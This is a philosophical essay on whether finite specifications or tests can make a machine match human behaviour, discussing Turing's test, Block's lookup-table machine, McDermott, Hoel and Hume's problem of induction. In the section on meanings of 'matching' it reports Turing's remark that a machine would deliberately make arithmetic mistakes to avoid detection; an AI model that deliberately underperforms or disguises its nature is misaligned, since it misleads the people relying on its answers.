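# Induction and generalisation in machine behaviour: can a system match human behaviour from a finite criterion?

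## What would count as a finite criterion for human behaviour

A finite criterion can check a machine's behaviour in only some cases, so the question is whether we can infer from those cases that the machine will match human behaviour in the rest. Suppose engineers put a thousand questions to a machine that converses by text, and readers judge that a person might have written each answer. A visitor then types a question that is not among the thousand. The issue is what, if anything, the earlier answers give the engineers reason to expect from the machine's reply.

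Philosophers have long argued about induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. The problem is practical for conversing machines, because people can write only finite specifications and finish only finite tests, while a machine might face far more conversations than anyone could check. A finite criterion is any finite specification that a system's behaviour has to satisfy. The best known is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In it, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The dispute is over whether satisfying some such criterion could be enough to make a machine behave like a person, or whether it would have to go beyond any criterion its makers gave it.

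A thousand correct answers do not guarantee that the next will be correct. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015) prove this in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence* for a very simple machine that answers every question yes or no. An observer may ask it any finite number of questions, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, and must then declare whether the machine would answer every possible question correctly. Suppose the observer approves a machine. A second machine could give the same answers except to one question the observer never asked, which it answers wrongly. The observer would ask the second machine the same questions, get the same answers and mistakenly approve it too. An observer who approves nothing also errs, by rejecting the machine that answers every question correctly. Asking more questions does not help as long as one remains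 unasked.

The engineers can still make a weaker claim than a guarantee. Suppose they drew their thousand questions at random from a large stock. If the machine failed on a proportion p of that stock, the chance of a thousand acceptable answers in a row would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.003. So they can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the machine fails on fewer than about three in a thousand questions from the stock. This figure applies to the visitor's question only if it is drawn from the stock in the same way, so it does not apply if she has thought hard about how to make the machine fail.

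### The behaviour function, and two kinds of inference

The engineers would like to know the machine's behaviour function, which assigns a response to every possible history of inputs. If H is the set of possible histories and R the set of possible responses, the function f gives each history h in H a response f(h) in R or, where chance plays a part, a probability P(r | h) for each response r. The function has to take histories rather than single inputs because the right reply to "Why?" depends on what came before it. Where chance plays a part, the history must also include the machine's own earlier replies, since two conversations that began with the same question may have gone different ways.

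The philosopher Ned Block used a similar idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to attack behavioural definitions of intelligence. He wrote that, to a first approximation, one can specify a disposition by a set of conditionals, perhaps an infinite set, each stating that if the system receives a certain input, it emits a certain output. He built a definition of conversational intelligence in order to refute it, and that definition requires sensible replies to a sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This phrase extends the requirement from what the questioner did say to everything he might have said, and the thousand checked answers cover only the former. From here on, "general capacity" will mean the ability to respond acceptably across that whole range, tested and untested.

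Someone could infer unchecked answers from checked ones either deductively or inductively. In a deductive inference, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The University of Minnesota Libraries' *Part Five*, a chapter of a logic textbook, gives the standard example: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and true premises support its conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* notes that loaves of a certain appearance have nourished people so far, which seems to justify expecting the next similar loaf to do the same. Shanahan's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* (2022) reviews the usual ways of sorting arguments into these two categories and finds problems with each. One option it considers is to stop sorting arguments and simply apply standards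 of evaluation to them. That is enough here, since we can ask of any inference about a machine whether its premises rule out a false conclusion.

The argument "The machine answered a thousand questions acceptably, so it will answer the next one acceptably" is inductive by that standard. An engineer who knew that the machine adds any two numbers by a correct procedure, and that nothing would interrupt the procedure, could instead deduce that it will answer a new sum correctly.

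Extrapolation is different because the machine does it, rather than the observer. A machine extrapolates when it responds to an input that the criterion does not cover. It cannot abstain, since an error message is a response and, in a conversation, so is silence. A machine that holds a thousand stored answers and prints "I don't know" to everything else is extrapolating, and doing it badly if the new question is "What is your name?" The opening case therefore involves two uncertainties, because the machine has to get from its criterion to a response and the engineers have to infer from their evidence what that response will be.

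### Lists, rules and tests

Finite criteria come in three kinds, which differ in what they leave unspecified. The simplest is a list of input histories, each paired with an acceptable response. A list is complete if it covers every history up to a fixed length, and partial if it covers only some of the possible histories. The engineers' thousand questions, with the answers their readers approved, are a partial list, which fixes the behaviour function at a thousand points and does not constrain it elsewhere.

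A finite set of rules, unlike a list, can cover cases its author never considered. Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it with a human clerk who calculates from a book of rules and has no authority to depart from them. The book is finite, but its rules for addition apply to sums that nobody has ever written down. He also gave a domestic example. A mother who wants Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning on his way to school can ask him each day, or she can put up a notice once in the hall, where he will see it whenever he leaves. Asking him each day is like making a list with an entry for every day, while the notice is a rule that also covers mornings she has not thought about. These examples leave open whether anyone could write such rules for all of human conversation.

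A test with a pass mark specifies who asks the questions, for how long, who judges the answers and how many failures the judge will tolerate, but it need not list any correct responses. Its questions can change each time someone runs it, so a machine cannot prepare by storing the answers to an earlier version. However, the test does not identify a single behaviour function, because many different ones would pass, including some that reach the mark by luck. Maguire and colleagues compare it to examining a student. Examiners cannot ask everything, so they choose questions whose answers support a conclusion about the rest of the subject, but a student may happen to have memorised exactly those questions. In their terms, a finite test cannot decide whether the student understands, though a good one can justify high confidence.

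### Three meanings of "matching"

The phrase "matches human behaviour" is also ambiguous, as an example from Turing's paper shows. A questioner asks the respondent to add 34957 to 70764. The respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing may have made the mistake himself or planted it, but it is the kind a person makes. He remarks later in the paper that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

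On the weakest reading, a machine matches human behaviour if each response is sensible for some person. The answers 105721 and 105621 both pass. This is roughly Block's standard, and he accepted that even nonsense is a sensible reply to "Let's see you talk nonsense". He thought the people writing the responses would need one definite character in mind, such as his Aunt Bertha, to be convincing, but the replies only have to be ones she might give.

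On a stricter reading, the machine must duplicate one particular person, Aunt Bertha, and say what she would say. If she would have got the sum right, the wrong answer 105621 counts as a failure, however human it looks. Block conceded that he had not shown his machine could do this. He thought this unimportant for his purpose, which was to show that sensible behaviour can come from an unintelligent source. He added that one could imagine the programmers working out her exact replies from a psychological or physiological theory of her.

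On the remaining, statistical reading, a machine matches a population if its responses have the same distribution as the population's. If, say, eight people in a hundred get this sum wrong, the machine should also get it wrong about eight times in a hundred, with the same sorts of slip. A machine that was always right would therefore fail, even though every answer was sensible. The result also depends on whether the comparison covers single answers or whole conversations. A machine that took each reply from a different member of the population could reproduce the right percentages on every question while claiming to be a widow in one line and a bachelor in the next. Comparing whole conversations would expose this, because no individual talks that way.

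Whether a finite criterion is enough can therefore depend on which reading of "human behaviour" is meant. If the aim is sensible replies, people of ordinary judgement can identify them, so the difficulty with a list is mainly its length. To list Aunt Bertha's replies, they would need to know what she would have said in conversations she never had, which no record of her life contains. Asking her the same question twice does not help much, because the second time she has already heard it. To match a population, they need probabilities, which a list of one response per input leaves out and which they can only estimate from a sample of people. Someone who says a finite list would be enough and someone who denies it may both be right, if the first is thinking of sensible replies and the second of a particular person.

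### Turing's imitation game

Turing began his paper with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a question about a game. He thought that relying on the ordinary meaning of the words would mean settling the original question by opinion poll, and he later called that question too meaningless to deserve discussion.

The game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them and must say at the end which is the man. A tries to mislead the interrogator, while B tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. The answers should be typed so that voices give nothing away, ideally over a teleprinter, a machine that sends typed text down a wire. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the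 part of A as when the players are a man and a woman. Later in the paper he has a man take the part of B, and the usual modern version has one person, one machine and a judge who must say which is which. The judge knows that one of the two is a machine and may ask about anything, but cannot demand a physical demonstration.

*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) argues that Turing varied the game's conditions because he was using it as a thought experiment and never meant to specify a controlled experiment. He asked whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well in the game. Practical contests did not begin until the early 1990s, according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025). Researchers have since tested language models on versions of the game.

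Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so a machine that fulfilled the forecast might still be somewhat easier to spot than a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats these figures as part of the forecast only, though people often quote them as the pass mark. On its reading, anyone running the test has to choose the length of questioning and the permitted rate of detection.

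Readers of Turing disagree about what passing his test was supposed to mean. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* says that, on the orthodox reading, the game gives an operational definition of thinking, one that equates a property with the result of a measurement. On this definition, a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a human being's. The philosopher Jack Copeland rejects that reading in his introduction to Turing's paper, and the text supports his view. Turing called the game a criterion, and he allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine would lose the game, so success could be enough to show thought without being required for it.

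By the definitions above, the game is a test with a pass mark, and it mixes two meanings of matching. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, which requires replies that are sensible for some person. The scoring is statistical, since it compares how often interrogators go wrong. The rules don't require the machine to imitate a particular person.

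### Four answers

One answer is that a complete list would suffice, because there are finitely many conversations of a given length and a machine could in principle store a reply for each, as Block's imaginary machine does. Another, which draws on David Hume's argument about inferring the unobserved from the observed, is that no partial list determines the right behaviour in the cases it omits. A third is that a finite set of rules can replace the list, as the rules of addition replace a table of sums. The last is that the machine must learn to generalise from examples, as Turing proposed when he suggested building a program like a child's mind and then educating it.

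## The view that a complete list of responses would be enough

Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, because people type at a limited speed on keyboards with a limited number of characters. If the keyboard has q characters and the two parties can type at most L characters between them in that time, every possible conversation is one of q + q^2 + … + q^L strings. Someone with unlimited patience could go through these strings, find each point at which it is the machine's turn, and write down a sensible reply. A machine that only looked up its replies in this complete list would have an acceptable answer to whatever the judge typed during the hour.

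Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy objected to Turing in 1956 that a machine might satisfy his criterion by looking up stored responses. They thought that a definition of thinking must therefore say something about how the machine arrives at its responses. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calls their remark casual and finds that almost everyone who has met the argument since has accepted it. The objection assumes that the machine would behave as Turing required and disputes only whether it would be thinking. It therefore works only if a finite list really would make the machine converse like a person.

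### Block's machine

Block gave the argument its first thorough treatment. He calls a string of sentences typable if a person could type them one after another in an hour or less. From all the typable strings, his programmers select those that read as a conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, and they record these on tape. If the judge goes first, the machine's lines are the even-numbered sentences. The machine then works as follows:

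1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every recorded string that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds every string that begins with A, B, C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues this way until the hour is up. If the programmers have done their job, it always has a reply, because the tape holds a continuation for anything the judge might type at any point.

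In another version, the machine searches a tree. The programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening remark. Beneath each reply they add a branch for every remark the judge could make next, with one reply to each, and continue to the end of the hour. In an example from McDermott, the judge opens with "It's so sunny today" and the machine replies that the forecast was for rain. If the judge then types "Yes, I lied", the machine follows that branch and types the reply stored there. Because it keeps its place in the tree, it can respond differently to the same words at different points in a conversation.

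The tree is much smaller than the tape, since it stores each shared beginning once and has only one reply at each point. If the judge can make n different remarks at each turn and has k turns, the tree needs n + n^2 + … + n^k replies. With three possible remarks and two turns, that is 3 + 9 = 12. McDermott notes that the index doesn't need to include the machine's replies, because the judge's remarks already determine them. The tree is then a behaviour function written out in full for every history of up to an hour.

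If the machine has a single fixed reply, two judges who type the same questions will get the same answers word for word, so McDermott has to assume that judges cannot compare notes. The string-searching machine avoids this problem by choosing among strings at random. If someone knew how frequent each string was in a population, the programmers could record the strings in those proportions, and the machine's choices could follow the same frequencies.

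The list must also include timing. The respondent in Turing's example took about thirty seconds to do a sum, and a judge would soon recognise a machine that printed every answer instantly. McDermott therefore stores, with each reply, the moment at which each character should appear. The judge's timing is harder. A judge could type the same sentence twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which. To answer, the machine would need a separate entry for every rhythm in which the judge might type every remark. McDermott avoids this by supposing that the machine receives each remark in one piece. This keeps the list smaller by excluding a question that a person who watched the typing could answer.

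### Extending the list to the senses

Block thought the same method could control a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every situation. Light and sound vary continuously, so a finite list could not include every value, but he argued that sufficiently fine rounding would make no difference to what anyone does. Suppose a device over each sense organ turned a reading of 0.111… into 0.11, and the person carried on as before. The rounded readings could then serve as the inputs, and only finitely many sequences of them could occur in a finite time.

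He believed that sensory physiology supported this claim about rounding, but he rested his case on an imaginary example of Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If the Martians otherwise resembled us, nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes, yet the number of picture sequences they could see in an hour is finite. A grid of 10,000 dots allows 2^10,000 pictures, so ten pictures a second for an hour allow 2^360,000,000 sequences, or about 10^108,000,000. The example establishes that an intelligent being could have a finite list of possible experiences. Whether human beings have such a list still depends on the claim about rounding.

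McDermott doubts that anyone could say exactly what should be on the robot's list. If the programmers include only physically possible sequences of inputs, they have to work out everything that might happen near the robot, such as a jet overhead that might call for a comment or an opponent's moves in a game of ping-pong. He suggests they might end up enumerating the positions and momenta of all the atoms within a light-hour. If they instead include every mathematically possible sequence, nearly all of them will be noise, in which past experience is no guide to what comes next. It is hard to say what would count as normal human behaviour in such a world, so the programmers might not know what to write.

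### The size of the list

Even for typed conversation, a complete list would be enormous. Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposed, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10^15 of them are meaningful. If an hour's test contains a hundred such sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible strings, compared with roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe. The tree needs fewer entries because it branches only at the judge's remarks. If the judge writes fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree needs about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 replies.

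These figures are too low, because a judge can also type misspellings and gibberish, and a complete list needs replies to those too. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, using 94 visible characters and a space, which allows about 7.3 × 10^988 strings of the full length. He then limits the judge to 10,000 common words, plus a few invented words and some punctuation, and estimates that about 3.3 × 10^367 remarks remain. He puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any known particle, so a complete set of replies to the judge's opening remark would not fit in the universe. Over fifty turns the number of positions rises above 10^18,000, somewhat more than the 10^17,500 that McDermott gives.

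### Feasibility, length and current events

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, and a definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe. An unintelligent machine with that capacity would refute the definition, even if nobody could build it.

Block added that the machine might not break any law of nature, since its tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible. He also suggested making the task easier by limiting the judge to Basic English, which has 850 words, or by having the machine aim to do only as well as ordinary people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. The machine might then manage with a few trees and some tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a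 psychiatrist by reacting to key words. Block admitted that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

His main reply works against a definition, but Copeland denies that Turing offered one. In a passage that McDermott quotes, Copeland and his fellow philosopher Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, where no such table could exist, a machine that did well in his game would be thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber goes further, arguing that even a short test excludes memorisation. The difference between logical and practical possibility also matters for finite criteria generally. A list could in principle specify an hour of human conversation, but engineers could not make a machine converse by giving it such a list.

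Another objection is that the list has a fixed length, so a judge could defeat the machine by continuing after its strings ran out. Block answered that people have a limit too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred. No single list is long enough for every conversation, but for any given length there is a list that is long enough. A machine that only has to match a mortal person needs only a list that lasts a lifetime.

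The objector can respond that people stop because they die or tire, whereas their ability to understand language has no built-in limit. Block granted that, if we ignore such interruptions, people probably have an unlimited capacity that the machine lacks. But describing this capacity requires separating memory and motivation from the mechanisms that process language, which goes beyond describing behaviour. This is a good answer to a behaviourist, but it leaves a real difference between the person and the list, since the person has some way of continuing past any point at which the list stops. Block tried to remove this difference too, by imagining a tape whose strings join up in a circle after a thousand years. If people can remember only two hundred years of conversation, they would never notice the repetition.

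A tape that the programmers recorded last year will have no good reply to a question about this week's news. Block pointed out that an intelligent person may not know the news either. The programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years, or they could keep updating the tape. This saves his argument about intelligence, but a list of conversations is still complete only for someone with a fixed background. A person's reply depends on what she read in the newspaper that morning, which is not part of the conversation, so the same typed history can call for different replies on different days. The robot's list could include the newspaper among its inputs, but the histories in it would have to start much earlier.

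### Who fills in the list

The programmers cannot copy most of the replies from records, because hardly any of the conversations on the list have ever taken place. They have to imagine each conversation and judge what it would be sensible to say, or derive the replies from a theory of the person they are imitating. The machine never extrapolates, since its list covers every input it can meet during the hour. The programmers extrapolated when they wrote the list, from the conversations they have known to some 10^750 others. They could do this only because they already had a general capacity to converse.

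Block similarly credited the machine's replies to its programmers. If the machine types a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape. He compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies that it did not devise. However, the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, whereas the programmers never see what the judge types.

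McDermott does not think this difference matters, and he rules out creating the table by having people act out all the conversations. His argument starts with an actor who answers the judge live, which is plainly cheating. Suppose instead that a vast crowd of actors records a reply to every possible next remark just before the judge makes it, and a machine plays back the one that fits. The judge still seems to be talking to the actors, with a short delay. Let the crowd work two remarks ahead, then three, until it has recorded the entire tree in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors. By Block's standard, however, that point comes when the tree is finished before the test begins, because nothing the judge says can then influence the actors. A crowd working only a few remarks ahead still finds out what the judge has said so far and concentrates on what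 could follow.

McDermott also requires the table to be exhaustive. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall the name. A programmer would naturally store it in a memory slot and use one set of branches for all names. McDermott forbids this because a program that used such methods to save enough space to be feasible would have to solve the ordinary problems of AI research, and would no longer be a trivial lookup machine. His rule excludes the combination of trees and tricks that Block suggested. The restriction is also useful here because a memory slot is a small rule that covers names nobody listed.

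McDermott's remaining ground rule leaves open the possibility that a computer program could model everything about a human mind except conscious experience. Given such a model of Aunt Bertha, a mechanical procedure could turn it into Block's table. The model repeatedly reads a remark, updates its store of beliefs and replies. The procedure replaces the reading step with a separate branch for every remark the judge could type. Because each branch fixes the remark, the procedure can compute the reply and the new beliefs in advance. It does the same for the judge's next remark, and continues until the hour runs out. By then the branches contain every effect the beliefs could have had on the replies, so the procedure can delete the beliefs. The result is the table, with no part of it written by an actor. McDermott compares this to a compiler rewriting a program to run faster. The table's replies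 still come from something that could already converse, in this case the model.

Block and McDermott also allow that a suitable table might arise by accident, without anyone having worked out the replies. But to pick it out from the far more numerous tables of gibberish, people would have to judge whether its replies were sensible, which takes much the same ability as writing them.

### What Block concluded about intelligence

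Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He used the name psychologism for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one of them is intelligent. Martians with mechanisms quite different from ours could also be intelligent, so long as they were not doing something as crude as searching an enormous memory for the next line. He thought a lookup machine that arose by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, and he suspected the same of a computer that imitated a person by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body.

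The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it gives sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this amendment places a condition on internal processing and so accepts psychologism. He also found it ambiguous, because it could require a system either to postpone the explosion until the test is over or to avoid it altogether. Some version of his machine might meet the first requirement, and human beings might fail to meet the second.

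McDermott challenges the comparison with a toaster by asking at which step in its conversion to a table the model of Aunt Bertha stops being intelligent. Every step preserves all of its replies and none seems to remove a mind, so he concludes that the table has whatever mental states the model had. This is not decisive, because small changes can add up to a large one, and Block would say that preserving the replies is not enough to preserve intelligence. McDermott is more persuasive about why the machine seems so stupid. People imagine a clerk who looks up answers he does not understand, and they treat the clerk as the whole machine, leaving out the table, which contains almost all of the machine's complexity.

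Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but blames its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If he is right, the complete list fails at its purpose, which was to make the machine converse as a person does. Block and McDermott both assume that it would succeed, though they disagree about whether the machine is intelligent. The fault could lie in the connection between the machine's words and its surroundings. A machine that receives only typed text can produce remarks about the weather, but they will not change when it starts to rain. A defender of the list could answer by switching to the robot, whose inputs include the rain, but a complete list would then have to cover far more than conversation.

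### Language models as lookup tables

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) uses lookup tables to argue that large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of their own, are not conscious. He argues by substitution, replacing one system with another that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In the basic case he considers, the model does not change while people use it. A simpler network, with a single but very wide layer between input and output, can approximate the model's responses as closely as anyone likes. A lookup table can in turn reproduce the simpler network's responses, because there are finitely many possible inputs.

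Hoel then applies scientific theories of consciousness to these systems. Researchers judge whether a system is conscious from its behaviour, which is the same for the model and the table. If a theory implies that the table is conscious, it must do so from this behaviour alone, since the table has no other relevant features, so no experiment could contradict the theory. If a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table is not, it makes different predictions where the evidence is the same, which Hoel counts as a refutation. He infers that no testable theory could imply that the model is conscious.

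An example in Block's paper suggests a reply. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves look like evidence of brilliance until we discover his method. Similarly, identical replies from a model and a table need not be equally good evidence if we know how each system produced them. Hoel rejects limiting the evidence to human behaviour as too restrictive, but this reply only requires researchers to consider how a system is built when they interpret what it does. McDermott's argument provides a further, partial reply, because a table derived from a model may inherit more from it than Hoel allows. The reply is partial because McDermott leaves conscious experience out of his claim.

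Whatever its merits as an argument about consciousness, the substitution gives a real example of a complete list. Nobody would have to imagine the replies, because a procedure could run the model on every possible input and record the probability of each response. If the model recognised 50,000 word fragments and accepted inputs of up to 1,000 of them, the table would need about 10^4,699 entries. The entries would come from the trained model, which can already respond to inputs that were not in its training data.

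Hoel is less sure that a table could replace a human being. He questions whether a person's behaviour function is clearly definable, and he notes that people keep learning, so the same input can produce a different output later. A fixed table cannot do this unless someone feeds it the whole history each time. Language models work this way, since their input at each turn includes the conversation so far, but Hoel argues that a system with such different inputs is not a true substitute for a person. Block's tree-searcher partly escapes this objection because it keeps its place in the tree, so it can respond differently to a repeated remark without anyone re-entering what came before. Its branches could include what Aunt Bertha would say after each lesson she might learn during the hour. This assumes that what she would say has a definite answer, or at least a definite probability, and the tree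 example cannot prove that assumption.

A complete list is therefore a coherent way to specify sensible conversation for a fixed time and a fixed background, but nobody could write one out for an hour-long conversation. On Block's figures, five remarks by the judge require about 10^75 stored replies and six require about 10^90, so a tree with one reply stored on each of the universe's 10^80 particles could cover only five. Any list that engineers can give a machine will omit almost all possible conversations, and the machine's replies in those will have to come from something else.

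## The view that no partial list settles the remaining cases

If a machine can receive only twenty questions and answers each with yes or no, it has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible behaviour functions, each of which assigns an answer to every question. Suppose its makers have listed the right answers to twelve. The list excludes every function that gets any of the twelve wrong. This leaves 2^8 = 256 functions, one for each combination of answers to the other eight questions. In general, with N possible inputs, n of them listed, and m possible responses to each, m^(N − n) behaviour functions fit the list.

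The list rules out all but one in every 4,096 functions, but it doesn't settle the thirteenth question. Of the functions that remain, 128 give the answer yes and 128 give no, and they split just as evenly on each of the other unlisted questions. If the makers added a thirteenth answer, 128 functions would remain, and these would split 64 to 64 on each of the seven questions left. Even a list of nineteen answers leaves two functions, which differ on the only open question. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several functions fit the same evidence but differ elsewhere.

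More realistic lists allow more functions. If the makers would accept either of two replies to one listed question, twice as many functions fit. If they want probabilities rather than single replies, one unlisted question leaves infinitely many functions, since the probability of a yes could be any number from 0 to 1. For conversation, suppose the makers list replies to a thousand opening remarks, drawn from Block's figure of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. If each of the other sentences had only two candidate replies, the number of functions that fit the list would have about 300 trillion digits.

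Most of these functions are absurd. If "Is seven prime?" and "Is 7 a prime number?" are both among the eight unlisted questions, half of the 256 functions answer one of them yes and the other no. Anyone would reject those functions because they know the two questions mean the same thing, but that knowledge is not in the list, so the list alone gives no reason to reject them.

### What an observer can decide by asking

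An observer who questions a finished machine faces the same difficulty. Maguire and colleagues proved that anyone who stops after finitely many questions misjudges at least one behaviour function, even if she knows all the right answers in advance.

The proof constructs this function from her own method. Unless she rejects every machine, including the one that is always right, she approves some machine g. Let f be a machine that gives the wrong answer to some question y that she did not ask g, and otherwise answers exactly as g does. She approves f too, even if she chooses her questions as she goes. Her first question does not depend on any reply, so she asks f the same one and gets the same answer. Her second question depends only on that answer, so it is also the same, and so on until she stops. The theorem shows that each observer can be deceived by some machine, but not that a single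 machine deceives everyone, since another observer might have asked y and caught the mistake. Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument similarly constructs, for each mechanical method of learning, a pattern that the method cannot learn.

The theorem allows input strings of any length, so some question always remains unasked. If there were only twenty possible questions, an observer could ask them all and never be wrong. In practice a large finite number has the same effect as an infinite one, since nobody could try 10^15 opening remarks on a machine.

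The observer also has only the replies to go on. Maguire and colleagues describe someone who chats for an hour over a video link and later learns that the other side was a recording. The conversation did not rule out a recording, but inspecting the equipment would have settled the question. Edward Moore showed in 1956 that even knowing a limit on the number of a machine's internal states can help.

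The theorem also sets a very high standard, because it counts the observer as mistaken if she misjudges a single machine because of a single answer. Few people would care about an error on one question in 10^15. On the authors' reading, Turing did not want certainty either. He hoped for satisfactory performance over a finite period and did not treat it as a reliable sign of perfect performance afterwards. The proof also requires the observer to ask the same next question whenever she has received the same replies. If she instead chose twelve of the twenty questions at random, she would have a 60 per cent chance of finding a single wrong answer, wherever it was.

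Maguire and colleagues quote Block's remark about two systems that always behave alike as an informal statement of their result, but he was making a different point. Unlike Block's systems, f and g give different answers to y, so an observer who happened to ask y could tell them apart.

### Hume's dilemma

The engineers need a further premise to get from the questions they have asked to those they haven't. The obvious candidate is that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason anyone has to believe this.

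One of Hume's examples is close to the imitation game. If we hear a voice talking rationally in the dark, we conclude that a person is there, because we have learned to connect such talk with people. That inference was very reliable until recently, but in typed conversation it is now sometimes wrong, because machines also produce rational talk.

Hume divided all reasoning into two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning concerns relations of ideas, such as that three times five is half of thirty, and nobody can deny its conclusions without contradiction. Reasoning about matters of fact concerns things that might have been otherwise. He argued that neither kind could establish that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

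We cannot demonstrate that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, because we can conceive of the opposite. We can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, or that all the trees flourish in December and decay in June. These things don't happen, but we can suppose without contradiction that they will. We can also suppose without contradiction that a machine will answer twelve questions correctly and the thirteenth wrongly, as half of the 256 functions do.

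An argument from experience fails for another reason. The engineers might point out that earlier machines that answered a thousand questions well usually answered the next one well too. This supports a prediction about the new machine only if it will resemble the earlier ones in that respect. That is the kind of assumption the engineers were trying to justify, so their argument is what Hume called "going in a circle".

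Hume observed that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same just because they look the same. People become confident only after a long run of similar trials. He asked what reasoning lets them draw a conclusion from a hundred trials that they could not draw from one, if the hundredth is just like the first. He said he could not find or imagine such reasoning, but was open to instruction. The engineers face the same question when they trust a thousand good answers more than one.

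Hume thought only "a fool or madman" would dispute that we should learn from experience. He explained this learning as a habit of expectation created by repeated experience. Henderson reports that scholars disagree about whether he meant that the resulting beliefs are unjustified or only that reasoning does not produce them. On either reading, habit describes what people do. That description is more useful to someone who wants a machine to do what people do than to a philosopher who wants a justification, although "expect more of the same" is too vague to program.

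### Replies to Hume

One reply is only that the next case will probably resemble the others. Henderson sets out a calculation that Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace developed, using the example of balls drawn from an urn. If all proportions of white balls are equally likely at the start, and w of the first N draws are white, the probability that the next ball is white is (w + 1)/(N + 2). Suppose the right answers to the twelve listed questions were all yes. If we treat each yes as a white ball, the probability of a thirteenth yes is 13/14, or about 93 per cent.

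If all 1,048,576 functions are instead treated as equally likely at the start, the 256 survivors split evenly on the thirteenth question, so the probability of another yes is one half. It would still be one half on the twentieth question after nineteen yeses. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning extend this result to learning methods in general. The function that returns yes for every question now has a starting probability of less than one in a million, compared with 1/21 in the first calculation, which treated all proportions of yeses as equally likely.

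There are many positions in between. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a family of rules which, for two possible outcomes, give the next yes a probability of (w + k)/(N + 2k), where k is any positive number. With k = 1 this is Laplace's rule, and the probability is 13/14. With k = 100 it is 112/212, about 53 per cent. With a larger k, the probability changes more slowly as answers come in, and the twelve answers don't determine which k to choose. Henderson concludes that such calculations probably contain an empirical assumption in their starting probabilities. A machine builder can still use them to work out exactly what follows from that assumption.

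Another reply is that a long run of similar cases needs an explanation. If a coin keeps landing heads, we infer that it has a bias, which will also affect later tosses. The philosophers David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster argue similarly from observed regularities to laws of nature. A critic can ask why a law that held only for the cases observed so far would not explain them just as well. Foster answers that such a law would be more mysterious than one without that limit.

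This answer is weaker for machines than for nature. If the makers of a machine knew the thousand questions in advance and stored the answers, its success would predictably stop at the end of the list. The engineers can partly address this by keeping their questions secret, since stored answers would then be a poor explanation of success. They then rely on what they know about how this machine came to answer well, rather than on a general belief that the future resembles the past.

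John Norton's account of induction rests on a similar idea. He denies that all inductive inferences share one principle and holds that each depends on particular facts about its subject. Other inductive inferences support those facts and rest on further facts in turn, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Philosophers disagree about whether a regress is any better than a circle, and Henderson doubts that Norton can avoid general rules entirely. Even so, the account is useful to engineers because it implies that they should find out how the machine works and what its makers gave it.

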